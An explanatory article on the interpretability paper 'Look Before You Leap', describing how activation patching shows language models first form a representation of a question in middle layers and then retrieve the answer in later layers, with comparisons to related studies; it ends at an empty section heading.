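# Variengien and Winsor's "Look Before You Leap": how language models split retrieval into reading the request and finding the answer

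## The paper's question and the tasks built to answer it

*Look Before You Leap* (2025), by Alexandre Variengien and Eric Winsor, studies how language models answer a question about a text, such as a short story, when both are in the prompt. In 18 open models, Variengien and Winsor found two stages of processing at the end of the prompt. The middle layers form a representation of what the question asks for, and the later layers use it to fetch the answer from the text. The stages are separate enough that they could take the representation of a question from one prompt, insert it into a run on another, and get the answer to the first prompt's question from the second prompt's text.

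The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies which computations a trained network performs. It began as Variengien's master's thesis project at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London where Winsor also worked. Variengien had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft, while Winsor gave feedback and helped to get the largest models running. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 13 December 2023 with the subtitle "A Universal Emergent Decomposition of Retrieval Tasks in Language Models", and Variengien posted a summary on the forum LessWrong six days later. Variengien and Winsor (2024) presented the paper under the same subtitle at a workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference. A revised version appeared in 2025 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, with the subtitle "Universal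 Emergent Mechanism for Retrieval in Language Models". The revision keeps the preprint's headline figures and the word "universal", which is the largest claim in either title.

### Looking for organs

Much interpretability work before this paper went from the bottom up. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied toy versions of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, with at most two layers and some of the usual parts left out. They thought researchers should understand the simplest models first and work up from there. Other researchers took a real model and traced the circuit behind one narrow behaviour, meaning the small set of components that together produce it. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning research, lists Variengien as a co-author of two such papers. One is about how GPT-2 small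 completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the other is about how GPT-2 judges that one number is greater than another.

A circuit of this kind is detailed, but it describes one behaviour in one model. Other behaviours may work differently, and other models may produce the same behaviour by different means. Variengien and Winsor objected that the field's results covered relatively narrow contexts and lacked concrete applications, so they studied models in less detail but more broadly. Variengien described the goal as a search for "organs", coarse structures with a recognisable function that appear in many models, whatever the subject of the prompt. Variengien preferred "organ" to "module" because it suggests a fuzzier boundary.

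The researchers study whole layers, so each experiment takes little enough compute to repeat on many models and tasks. These experiments can locate a step of the computation but not show how the parts inside a layer carry it out, so Variengien and Winsor added a separate case study of a single model. They also had a practical motive, since someone who knows where a model represents the request might be able to correct it there when a text contains planted instructions.

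### What goes on inside a language model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces into which software cuts text, and they can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings information to a token position from earlier positions, never later ones. It consists of many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern for selecting positions. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately.

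Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Elhage and colleagues gave the running total at a position the name residual stream. If z(k, l) is the residual stream at position k after layer l, a(k, l) the output of attention and m(k, l) the output of the MLP, then

z(k, l) = z(k, l − 1) + a(k, l) + m(k, l).

In GPT-2, the starting value z(k, 0) is a vector for the token plus a vector for its position in the text. The stream after the final layer is this starting value plus everything the layers added.

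The model computes a prediction at every position, but only the one at the last token position continues the prompt. There, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The information needed for the answer has to reach this position through attention before the last layer. Variengien and Winsor therefore concentrate on this position, and they want to know in what order information about the question and information about the story take effect there.

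Observing the values in the stream would not settle this, because a value can be present without affecting the output. Researchers usually use activation patching instead, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. On the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts "Paris". On the target prompt "The Colosseum is in", it predicts "Rome". The third run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the value at one layer and one position with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that value was enough to produce the source behaviour in the target text, and if it stays "Rome", the relevant information is elsewhere.

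Variengien and Winsor write M(x | A ← A(x′)) for the output of model M on the target prompt x when the value at point A in the network comes from the source prompt x′. The model computes everything before A from x as usual, and everything that depends on A uses the substituted value. They call this a single-input interchange intervention, "single" because they replace one variable at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda list causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for the technique, and some researchers also use "activation patching" for knocking out a component. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, and activation patching has that meaning here.

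### ORION

Patching needs pairs of prompts. In a study of many models and subjects, these pairs must all have the same logical form, or researchers would have to work out what a given output means separately for each task. Variengien and Winsor therefore built ORION ("Organized RetrIeval Operations for Neural networks"), a collection of 15 retrieval tasks. In each task, the model must return one item that a given context determines.

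One prompt contains a short story set in Valencia, in which a veterinarian introduces himself as Christopher. The prompt then gives the question "What is the city of the story?" and the beginning of an answer, "The story takes place in". Variengien and Winsor represent the story, the context C, as a table.

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
| veterinarian | Character job |

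They represent the question, which is the request R, as a query in the style of SQL, the standard language for looking things up in databases:

SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role=City

In general, a request selects a target attribute from the rows where a filter attribute has a given value. Applying the request to the context gives the correct answer, R(C), which here is "Valencia". Variengien and Winsor call it the label token, because one token is always enough to identify the answer to an ORION prompt. Changing the filter to Role=Main Character gives "Christopher" from the same table.

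Variengien and Winsor set five requirements for ORION's tasks, which they call structured, decomposable, single token, monotasking and flexible. They consider "decomposable" the most important. It means that within a task, any request makes sense for any context. For two prompts with contexts C1 and C2 and requests R1 and R2, the crossed answers R1(C2) and R2(C1) must therefore exist, as well as the ordinary answers R1(C1) and R2(C2).

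A second story from the collection, about an architect named Michael in Cusco, illustrates the reason. Suppose the source prompt pairs the Valencia story with a question about the city, and the target prompt pairs the Cusco story with a question about the main character's name. Without intervention, the model should answer "Valencia" to the first and "Michael" to the second. The experimenter then copies a value from the source run into the target run. If the output is still "Michael", the patch changed nothing that matters. If it is "Valencia", the patch carried over a finished answer. If it is "Cusco", the patch carried over the request and left the context alone, because "Cusco" answers the source question about the target story and is the correct reply to neither prompt. Without the requirement, this third answer often wouldn't exist. Counterfact, an existing dataset of facts, fails for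 this reason because a question about a capital city has no answer when the subject is a famous person.

Besides limiting the answer's length, the "single token" condition requires that different requests never have the same answer in the same context, so that the next token alone shows which request the model carried out. The condition does not apply across contexts. Variengien and Winsor drew the city of each of their 100 stories from a list of at most five, so many pairs of stories share a city. For those pairs, a copied answer and a copied request look the same whenever the source prompt asks for the city. Averaging over many pairs can reduce this problem somewhat, but a single pair is weak evidence.

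The tasks must also be "structured", which means that every prompt is represented as a table and a query, so the same analysis can run on all tasks without hand labelling. "Monotasking" means that exactly one row of the table matches the filter, so the request is never ambiguous. "Flexible" means that the tasks vary in subject and difficulty. Automatic tests in the code check the decomposable, single-token and monotasking conditions on every task.

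### Six domains

The 15 tasks fall into six domains, with between one and three tasks in each.

| Domain | Tasks | Example prompt, shortened | Label token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 3 | The Valencia story, then a question about the main character's name | Christopher |
| Translation | 3 | An English article on climate work, then a French version that breaks off just before the surname of an urban planner | Thomas |
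| Factual recall | 2 | On which continent did Muhammad Ali live? | America |
| Variable binding | 3 | Anthony has 50 blue, 10 red and 20 green pencils; a worked sum breaks off after "the number of green pencils (" | 20 |
| Induction | 1 | A repeated list of random string pairs such as etmNX:TzgIS, ending in "etmNX:" | T |
| Type hint understanding | 3 | Python code with a rectangle W and a circle D, ending in a call to the function that computes a circumference | D |

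Most of these tasks look nothing like a database, and the abstract representation has to be interpreted loosely to cover them. In the translation task, each row is a named person, the attribute is the sentence in which the name occurs, and the request is the unfinished French sentence that the name has to complete. In the Python task, the context is a set of variables with their types. The circumference function is defined to take a circle, so the request is effectively for the variable whose type is Circle.

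Variengien and Winsor made the prompts with a partly automatic procedure. They asked ChatGPT for a template with blanks, such as a story with gaps for the city and the name, and then for values to fill them. A program combined the values into tables and queries, and simple text substitution turned these into prompts. The question-answering stories needed more than substitution, so for each one the researchers fixed the character's name, occupation and action, the city, the season and the time of day, the order in which these should appear, and a "master story" to imitate. They then asked GPT-4 to write a single paragraph of less than 150 words that stuck as closely as possible to the master story. They wanted to leave GPT-4 little room to add details, so that the listed elements would describe the story almost completely.

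Variengien and Winsor wrote the questions themselves, with three phrasings each for the city, the name and the occupation. In the basic version, the prompt ends with a phrase like "The story takes place in", which repeats the request, so a model could answer without using the question. Another version always ends with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark, so the model has to use the question. Only larger models can do this version. A third version puts the question before the story. They also made a mixed set from all three versions but do not count it among the 15 tasks.

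Factual recall is the only task in which the answer isn't in the prompt for the model to copy. A question about Muhammad Ali doesn't contain the word "America", so the model must have learned the answer in training. The prompt also doesn't divide neatly into context and request, so Variengien and Winsor treat the person's name as a context with a single entry and the rest of the question as a request with no filter. They included factual recall to allow comparison with earlier interpretability work on it. To keep the task decomposable, they built two new datasets in which every question suits every subject, and they kept only subjects about which GPT-2 answered all the questions correctly. That left 243 notable people and 94 countries. Later layers can't literally fetch the answer "from the text" in this task, so a result here supports a looser claim, that the model determines what kind of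 fact to look for before it recalls the fact.

### Models and the accuracy filter

The 18 models come from four families, GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2, and range from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Two of the Falcon models were further trained to follow instructions, and the rest are base models, trained only to continue text. The models date from 2019 to 2023, so the results come from systems several generations older than those in use in late 2026.

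Variengien and Winsor measured accuracy as the share of prompts on which the model's most probable next token is the label token. GPT-2 small, with 125 million parameters, reaches 100% on the simplest question-answering task, and every model above 6 billion parameters scores over 70% on every task. They analysed a model on a task only if its accuracy exceeded 70%, which left 106 pairs of model and task. The filter is sensible, since there is little point in asking how a model solves a problem it mostly gets wrong, but it means that "universal" covers only tasks a model already does well. It also means that most of the small models' pairs come from the easier tasks.

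## Moving a request from one prompt to another

Variengien and Winsor ran the same experiment on all 106 pairs of model and task that passed the accuracy filter. In *Look Before You Leap* they call it residual stream patching, because it is activation patching applied to the whole residual stream at the last token position. They copy the stream after some layer L from a run on a source prompt x1, with request R1 and context C1, into a run on a target prompt x2 from the same task, with request R2 and context C2. With n for the last position, the output is

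M(x2 | z(n, L) ← z(n, L)(x1)).

Variengien and Winsor do this at every layer. For each task, they average the results over 100 pairs of prompts drawn at random from a set of 100 prompts.

### Three possible answers

In the Valencia and Cusco example, the question in x1 is about the city in the first story, and the question in x2 is about the main character's name in the second. The patch changes only the last position, which earlier positions can't read from, so the model processes the Cusco story and its question as before. x1 can affect the output only through the one saved vector.

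As expected, patching at an early layer makes no difference, because the vector at the last position contains little information from the rest of the prompt. The model still answers "Michael", R2(C2). At a late layer, the saved vector already contains the answer "Valencia", R1(C1), so the model outputs that instead.

Patching can produce the crossed answer "Cusco", R1(C2), only at a layer where the stream contains the request in a form that works on a different story and doesn't yet contain an answer that would override the search. If the vector instead recorded the position of "Valencia" in the first story, the later layers would pick up whatever word was in that position in the second. Variengien and Winsor call it request-patching when a patch makes the model confidently output R1(C2).

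The later layers can still attend to the wording of R2 in the target prompt, so R2 also competes with the transplanted R1. When request-patching works, the model answers R1 anyway. The 2023 version of *Look Before You Leap* describes the intervention as removing the later layers' access to the request, which is true of R1's wording but not of R2's.

### Scoring a patched run

Even without a patch, models differ in how much probability they give the correct token, so Variengien and Winsor rescale their measurements. Normalised probability is the mean probability of an answer after patching, divided by the mean probability that the unpatched model gives the correct token. Normalised accuracy is (a − g) / (b − g), where a is the accuracy after patching, g is the accuracy of answering a random request about the given context, and b is the model's ordinary accuracy on the task. It is 0 when a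 equals g and 1 when a equals b.

As an invented example, suppose an unpatched model gives the correct token a mean probability of 0.60 and ranks it first 90% of the time. Each prompt asks one of three questions, so answering one at random would be right a third of the time. After patching, R1(C2) has a mean probability of 0.45 and ranks first 80% of the time. Its normalised probability is 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%, and its normalised accuracy is (0.80 − 0.33) / (0.90 − 0.33) = 82%. Both scores can exceed 100% if the patch makes the task easier, and normalised accuracy can fall below zero.

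The two scores treat chance differently. Two prompts drawn at random sometimes ask the same question, in which case R1(C2) and R2(C2) are the same token and the model can output it even if the patch has no effect. Normalised accuracy corrects for this, but dividing by the baseline does not. With three equally common questions, a third of the pairs would score near 100% whether or not the patch worked, and the rest would need to average only 55% to bring the overall score to 70%. The paper mentions only the division, but in the LessWrong post Alexandre Variengien describes a normalised probability whose zero is random guessing. A score of 70% is a stronger result under that definition.

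### Three limit layers

Variengien and Winsor first show the experiment on Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, using the question-answering task in which every prompt ends with "The answer is" and a quotation mark. Patching before layer 13 has no effect, and the model still gives R2(C2) 100% normalised probability. Between layers 14 and 15, the normalised accuracy of R1(C2) jumps from 0 to 1. Patching at layers 15 and 16 thus makes the model answer the transplanted request about the target story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Patching after layer 27 makes it output R1(C1) with more than 80% normalised probability, so the patch in effect hard-codes the source prompt's answer.

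They summarise each such profile by three layers.

| Limit layer | Definition | Pythia-2.8b |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Last layer where patching leaves R2(C2) above 80% normalised probability | 13 |
| L2 | Layer where patching gives R1(C2) its highest normalised probability | 16 |
| L3 | First layer where patching gives R1(C1) more than 80% normalised probability | 27 |

Both versions of the paper mistakenly swap two labels here, with R1(C1) in the definition of L1 and R2(C2) in the definition of L3. Taken literally, these definitions would put L1 at the end of the network and L3 at the beginning, which doesn't fit the values Variengien and Winsor report.

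Every model that can do this task has a span of layers, between 40% and 80% of its depth, where R1(C2) gets more than 80% normalised probability. The span looks the same in the base Falcon models and the ones trained to follow instructions. Variengien and Winsor take this as a sign that such training changes a model's internals only superficially, but two tuned models from one family are weak evidence for that.

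### The full set of models and tasks

Patching at L2 gives R1(C2) at least 70% normalised probability in 98 of the 106 pairs of model and task. Variengien adds that 56 of the pairs exceed 90%. The effect appears in every model studied, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70b. Each score comes from the pair's best layer, selected on the same runs. This inflates the scores a little, but a jump like the one in Pythia-2.8b is far too large for selection to explain.

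Request-patching also works across prompt formats. In the mixed set of question-answering prompts, the saved vector can come from a prompt with the question before the story and go into one with the question after it. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the vector represents the meaning of the question and not surface features of the text. Prompts with the question first are also a demanding test because the model processes the question before the story and could in principle prepare only that answer. Yet patching in a different request later can still make the model retrieve a different item from the same story.

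"Meaning" has a narrow sense here, because these questions ask only for a city, a name or an occupation. ORION has no requests that combine several conditions, such as asking for the home country of one character among many who live in the same city. When a LessWrong commenter asked about such cases, Variengien guessed that the result would generalise and that the request might form in several steps, but had not tested this. Variengien also had not checked whether the saved vectors for one request resemble each other across different stories.

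### A score from causal abstraction

Variengien and Winsor also describe the result using causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simple algorithm that it supposedly implements. A researcher matches each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network, makes the same replacement in both, and checks whether their outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which they do.

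The algorithm here has two steps. It keeps the request and the context apart, then combines them into an answer. For the last token position, it makes one prediction for each limit layer. Replacing the stream at L1 should change nothing, replacing it at L2 should change the request, and replacing it at L3 should change the answer itself. If a square bracket counts as 1 when the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is the average over pairs of prompts of

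The score is the fraction of these three conditions that hold: the output is R2(C2) after patching at L1, R1(C2) after patching at L2, and R1(C1) after patching at L3.

This formula corrects the one in *Look Before You Leap*, which repeats the swapped labels. Variengien and Winsor leave out replacements of the context, because keeping x2's story and inserting x1's request is the same operation as keeping x1's request and inserting x2's story. They then rescale the score as they do accuracy, so that 0% is random guessing and 100% is the model's ordinary performance. The rescaled score exceeds 85% in 91 of the 106 pairs.

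This result adds less to the 98 of 106 than it might seem, because Variengien and Winsor compute the score from the same runs they used to choose L1, L2 and L3. The definitions of L1 and L3 require the predicted answer to have more than 80% normalised probability, so two of the three terms are almost guaranteed to be high. If both equal 1, the score exceeds 85% whenever the L2 term exceeds 55%.

Variengien and Winsor chose the 80% threshold arbitrarily, and they point out that a higher one would artificially raise the score by pushing L1 towards the first layer and L3 towards the last, where the predictions are trivially true. With a lower threshold, the claim about where the stages begin and end would be bolder and harder to satisfy. Only the middle term tests whether request and context are separable.

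### Where the pattern breaks

Request-patching seems absent on the induction task in large models. In this task, the request is the string that ends the prompt. The model has to bring it to the last token, find its earlier occurrence in the list and copy what came next. In other models, L2 comes earlier for this task than for the others, as expected when forming the request takes only copying.

Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models don't split the task into two stages because it is too simple. Bringing the string forward and looking up its partner could each take a single layer, and a wide layer has room for many parallel computations. A large model might therefore do both jobs several times in overlapping layers, so that there is no layer where the request is complete but the search hasn't started. They did not test this explanation. If it's right, the two-stage pattern depends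 on how difficult the task is relative to the size of the model. That complicates a claim of universality, because more tasks may be simple for a larger model.

Llama 2 70b departs from the pattern differently. Its L2 falls between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task, and L1 and L3 fall in the same narrow region. For factual recall, induction and translation, the peak is at exactly layer 42. In Falcon 40b, the closest model in size, the limit layers are spread out as they are in smaller models. Variengien and Winsor don't know whether Llama's size or some detail of its architecture is responsible, and they couldn't separate the two with only one model of this kind. L2 is the layer where R1(C2) does best, so tasks can share a peak even if request-patching works badly on some of them.

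### Factual recall, task vectors and binding IDs

Earlier work on factual recall had found a similar order of events using a different method. Geva and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beat music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". They found that attention first brings information about the relation, here ownership, to the last token, and that later layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's position. If the relation is the request and the subject is the context, request-patching should transfer the relation and leave the subject unchanged, as Variengien and Winsor observed. Agreement between two methods is better evidence for this order than either result alone, though the two studies used different datasets, so one does not replicate the other.

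In the LessWrong post, Variengien compares request-patching with the work in two papers that had come out shortly before. Hendel and colleagues (2023) gave models a few examples of a task, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Banana →". They saved the residual stream at the last arrow and inserted it at the arrow of a prompt without examples. The model often performed the task on the new word, so they called the saved state a task vector. Variengien and Winsor use the same operation, but an ORION prompt usually states the request and supplies a long context, while Hendel and colleagues' model has to infer the task from examples and apply it to a short query.

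In one of Variengien's examples, the saved vector specifies which item to look up as well as what kind of task to do. The source prompt ends "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" and the target prompt ends "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", with further examples of the pattern before each. The patched model outputs "3", the partner of B. If the vector saved at the source prompt's final colon carried only the general task of repeating the earlier pairing, the model would output "E", the partner of C.

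Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models store a context. When a text states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model has to keep track of which person goes with which country. They found evidence that it does this with binding IDs, components shared by the members of each pair. By changing these components, they could make a model answer "Bangkok" when asked where Alice lives. Variengien considers the findings complementary, since binding IDs concern how the model organises the context and request-patching concerns what it looks for there. At the time of the post, it was still an open question whether a model turns a request into a binding ID before it searches.

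### What whole-layer patching can locate

Variengien and Winsor's abstract describes the middle layers at the last token as the place where the model processes the request. The experiment doesn't establish that, and they have doubts too. Turning the words of a question into a usable request probably takes several layers, yet the accuracy of R1(C2) in Pythia-2.8b jumps from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring layers. They suspect that much of this processing happens earlier, at the tokens of the question, and that attention copies the finished request to the last token around layer 15. In the post, Variengien describes L2 as an "interface" between understanding and retrieval and warns against treating the three limit layers as places where particular computations happen. So the order in which information takes effect at the last token may be universal, which is a weaker claim than that there is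 a universal place where models understand questions.

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the last token's residual stream on a request about the weather with the stream from a greeting. In Gemma 3 4B, the average effect over five requests, measured in the score of the model's original first choice, rose from 3.4 at layer 15 to 10.7 at layer 33, with no peak in between. They note that replacing the whole stream also replaces everything earlier layers put there, so it can't reveal where the model first performed a computation. The same limit applies to a patch at layer 16 of Pythia-2.8b, which moves the combined output of 16 layers. Comparing neighbouring layers shows the layer at which the request reaches the last token, but not where the model formed it.

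Wu and colleagues also compared requests that need different tools. In Qwen 3 4B, patching the last token at layer 21 recovered 14% of the difference between two tools' scores, and patching it at layer 23 recovered 69%. This resembles the jump in Pythia-2.8b, in a newer model and on a more practical task. But it is not another case of request-patching, because the prompts use a fixed list of tools. R1(C1) and R1(C2) are therefore the same, and the patch could carry either the request or the finished choice.

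Whole-layer patching can also miss a separation that exists. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They saved the last token's stream at layer 15 and inserted it into a run on another question, such as which day is five days after Thursday. In 81% of such cases, the model added the source prompt's number to the target prompt's day, here giving Saturday. The number behaves much like a request in ORION. But the same method couldn't transfer the day alone, because the number reaches the last token first. By the time the day arrives, the stream contains both, and patching it moves both.

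Feucht and colleagues then trained a method to find a small part of the stream that represents the day, and replaced only that part. Doing this just before the MLP of layer 18 gave the expected answer in 98.7% of test cases. The day and the number were therefore separable, although replacing the whole vector couldn't show it. Likewise, a failed patch in the induction task may mean only that request and answer overlap in time, as Variengien and Winsor suppose, and not that the model mixes them up. The exceptions are therefore weaker evidence against universality than they first appear. But the result gives universality only modest support beyond ORION, because it comes from one model and a task where the model computes the answer instead of finding it in the text.

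*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason for caution. It tested task vectors and a related method, function vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original papers had used only a handful of models. The results varied greatly, and many models showed no improvement or got worse. Task vectors were unreliable on Pythia 6.9B, for example, even though request-patching works well across the Pythia family.

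The two findings are compatible because the tests differ in difficulty. A task vector has to replace a whole set of worked examples in a prompt that doesn't state the task, whereas request-patching swaps one well-formed question for another in models that already answer both kinds reliably. But Da Silva and colleagues show that a patching result can transfer badly to model families outside the original study. Variengien and Winsor's 18 models cover a wide range of sizes but only four families, so it is still a conjecture that the result they call "universal" holds in other models.

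## Which components fetch the answer

Patching a whole layer shows when a request takes effect at the last token, but not which parts of the later layers then find the answer. Variengien and Winsor looked for these parts in one model, Pythia-2.8b, using the basic question-answering task with added questions about the season and the time of day. They concluded that reading the request and finding the answer are separate at the scale of layers, but not among individual attention heads and MLPs. The case study supports a narrower conclusion, and later researchers have found sets of heads with a stable role in retrieval.

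### Measuring what one component adds

Each head and MLP can affect the prediction directly, through its output's contribution to the final token scores, and indirectly, by changing the input of every later component. Variengien and Winsor measured only the direct contribution, using path patching, which is activation patching restricted to one route through the network. They replaced a component's output with its output from a "corrupted" prompt containing a different question, but only on the route to the final scores, so later components still received the original output.

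They judged each run by a difference D, the score of the correct token minus the average score of the tokens that would answer other questions about the same story. The direct effect of a component c is

DE(c) = D − D(c ← corrupted),

where the last term is an average over several corrupted prompts. They divided this by the total effect, which is the fall in D when every direct contribution comes from the corrupted prompt at once. As an invented example, suppose D is 5 in the ordinary run, 4.4 after replacing one head's contribution and −1 after replacing all of them. The head's direct effect is 0.6, the total effect is 6, and the head accounts for 10% of it.

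This measure seems to count a component that raises the scores of all names whenever the question asks for a name, whatever the story contains, although *Look Before You Leap* says it ignores such a component. The corrupted prompt asks for something else, so the substitution removes the boost and the correct name loses its advantage. A large direct effect therefore doesn't prove that a component found anything in the story.

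### Different prompts, different components

The largest direct effects came from MLPs in late layers, but these effects varied greatly between prompts. Variengien and Winsor compared the components responsible for more than 3% of the total effect on each prompt, and found that two prompts shared only 18% of them on average. The random choice of corrupted prompts explains little of this variation, because repeated measurements on the same prompt overlapped by 83% when they used 20 corrupted prompts and by 73% when they used three.

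| Prompts compared | Average overlap of top contributors |
|---|---|
| All questions | 18% ± 16 |
| City | 23% ± 24 |
| Occupation | 28% ± 21 |
| Character's name | 33% ± 20 |
| Season | 43% ± 12 |
| Time of day | 56% ± 10 |
| Same prompt, measured again | 83% |

Prompts with the same question overlap more, so the components depend partly on the request, but they also depend on the answer. In prompts that ask for the city, Variengien and Winsor found heads that attend to the city's name and contribute directly only when it is one particular city. Head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3) does this for Valencia, and the 2023 version of *Look Before You Leap* names L22H9 for Cusco. Heads like these could explain why the city question has the lowest overlap and the widest spread, since two stories set in Cusco would share a head that a story set in Valencia doesn't use.

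The term "city-specific" calls for some caution because the stories use at most five cities. A head that is active for Cusco but not for the other four might also respond to many cities outside the dataset. The 3% threshold may also exaggerate the differences, since a component that supplies 3.5% of the effect on one prompt and 2.5% on another counts as absent from the second. An average of 18% is also compatible with a small core of components that contribute to nearly every prompt.

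### Comparing a transplanted request with a natural one

When request-patching makes the model answer a different question, the later layers may be working normally, or the patch may be forcing the right output artificially. To find out which, Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at layer 16 from prompts that ask for the character's name into prompts that ask for the season. Without the patch, the model answered both questions with 100% accuracy and gave the correct token an average probability of 0.85 for names and 0.51 for seasons. With the patch, it gave the name of the character in the target story a probability of 0.69 and the season a probability near zero.

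For comparison, Variengien and Winsor built a reference prompt for each pair by joining the target's story, C2, to the source's question, R1. On this prompt, the model gives R1(C2) without any intervention. If request-patching uses the normal mechanism, the components should behave in the patched run much as they do on the reference prompt.

The components mostly behaved as they did in the reference. Heads that had attended to the season stopped doing so, and other heads began to attend to the name and raise its score. Compared with the reference, direct effects were about 11% lower for heads and 5% higher for MLPs, and the heads' attention to the name was about 7% lower. The paper's formula measures changes in direct effect as shares of the total effect, so the heads could have lost more than 11% of their own contribution.

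The patched run and the reference shared 57% of their top contributors, compared with 18% for unrelated prompts and 83% for a repeated measurement. The later layers therefore seem to use many of their usual components, with some substitutions.

### Copying attention alone

If heads fetch the answer by attending to it, copying their attention might be enough to retrieve it. Variengien and Winsor tested this with what they call attention patching. They kept the question about the season but gave every head the attention to the story that it had on the reference prompt. This raised the name's probability to only 0.14, while the season had 0.06 and other tokens had about 0.80.

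| Compared with the reference prompt | Request-patching | Attention patching |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of heads | −11% | +9% |
| Direct effect of MLPs | +5% | −26% |
| Top contributors in common | 57% | 56% |

The attention heads contributed at least as much as on the reference prompt, so the shortfall is in the MLPs. The proportion of shared components is almost the same for the patch that works and the one that fails, so it can't be used to detect the problem. This weakens the 57% as evidence that request-patching preserves the natural mechanism, and the sizes of the contributions are better evidence.

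Variengien and Winsor conjecture that the late MLPs correct an inconsistency. During attention patching, the heads add a name while the residual stream still contains a request for a season, and the MLPs might then lower the name's score. Request-patching replaces the whole stream, so this conflict would not arise. Other researchers had found MLPs that counteract changes elsewhere in a model, but Variengien and Winsor did not test whether this happens here.

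A simpler possibility is that the MLPs normally raise the scores of names when the stream contains a request for a name, but not when it contains a request for a season. Their smaller contribution could mean either that they stop raising those scores or that they actively lower them. In both cases, attention to the right word isn't enough for Pythia-2.8b to answer confidently.

### Heads that carry the request

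Path patching to the final scores can miss components that matter to retrieval. A head might determine which item to select and pass that information to later heads, yet have a direct effect close to zero. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found heads with a stable role by examining what determines where they attend.

An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key and a value at every earlier token. How well the query matches each key determines how much attention that token receives, and the head sums the values, weighted by that attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues gave Llama-70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" with a request to find the fruit. They saved the queries of selected heads at the end of this prompt and inserted them into a run with another list and a request for a vehicle. If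 the queries encode the request, the model should select the fruit in the second list. This is the crossed answer R1(C2) again, but the patch changes only a small part of the computation at the last token.

Patching one head often had too weak an effect, partly because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore trained a selection procedure to find heads that work as a group, and it selected 79, under 2% of the model's total. On new examples, patching the queries of these "filter heads" made the intended item the most probable one in the list 86.3% of the time (a causality score of 0.863). The heads had been selected on object categories, but they also worked for people's professions (0.836). They did worse on landmarks' countries (0.576) and people's nationalities (0.504), and failed on rhymes (0.041).

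The model also needs these heads to select an item. When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the heads from attending to the list, accuracy on examples the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 22.5%. Blocking the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting items and checking whether a category was present depended much less on the heads selected for those tasks. Blocking those heads left accuracy at 89.8% and 98.6%, respectively.

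So a small group of heads can carry a portable request, and modularity isn't confined to whole layers. This doesn't contradict the measurements in Pythia-2.8b, a model 25 times smaller. Variengien and Winsor measured which components write the answer into the final scores, while Sen Sharma and colleagues measured which queries determine the item to select. The same model could use a stable set of heads to select the item and a varying set to output it. But path patching to the output can't establish the general claim that individual components show no modularity.

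### When the question comes first

Filter heads work poorly when the question comes before the list. Patching queries between two question-first prompts gave a causality score near zero, but request-patching succeeded on ORION's mixed set of question-first and question-last prompts.

Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute their failure to where the model checks the items. When the question comes first, the model can check each item as it processes the list and store the result, a kind of "match" flag, at that item's position. At the last token, it then only has to find the flag. They tested this by replacing the vectors at the items' positions with vectors for the same words in neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. In another test, they planted a flag on an item that fitted neither the source's request nor the target's, and the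 model selected that item.

The interventions differ in how much they replace. Patching the filter heads changes the queries of 79 heads but leaves the original request in the residual stream, where other components can still use it. Request-patching replaces the whole stream at the last token, and therefore the input to every later head and MLP at that position. Neither intervention changes the flags stored at the items' positions.

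The size of the patch can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sen Sharma and colleagues also patched the whole residual stream at the last two tokens. When the question came last, middle-layer patches produced the crossed answer about 70% of the time. When the question came first, the patches raised the crossed answer's score, but never enough to overtake the original answer. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the models or the tasks. Llama-70B may rely more on flags than the older models did, and a fruit in a list may be easier to flag than the main character in a story. The average for the mixed set could also hide weaker results when the target prompt has the question first.

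The filter heads still carry the request when the question comes first. Queries saved from these heads on question-first prompts also worked on question-last prompts, with a causality of 0.398. The model seems to have two ways to use a request, and to rely more on one or the other depending on whether the question comes first or last.

### Heads that copy the answer

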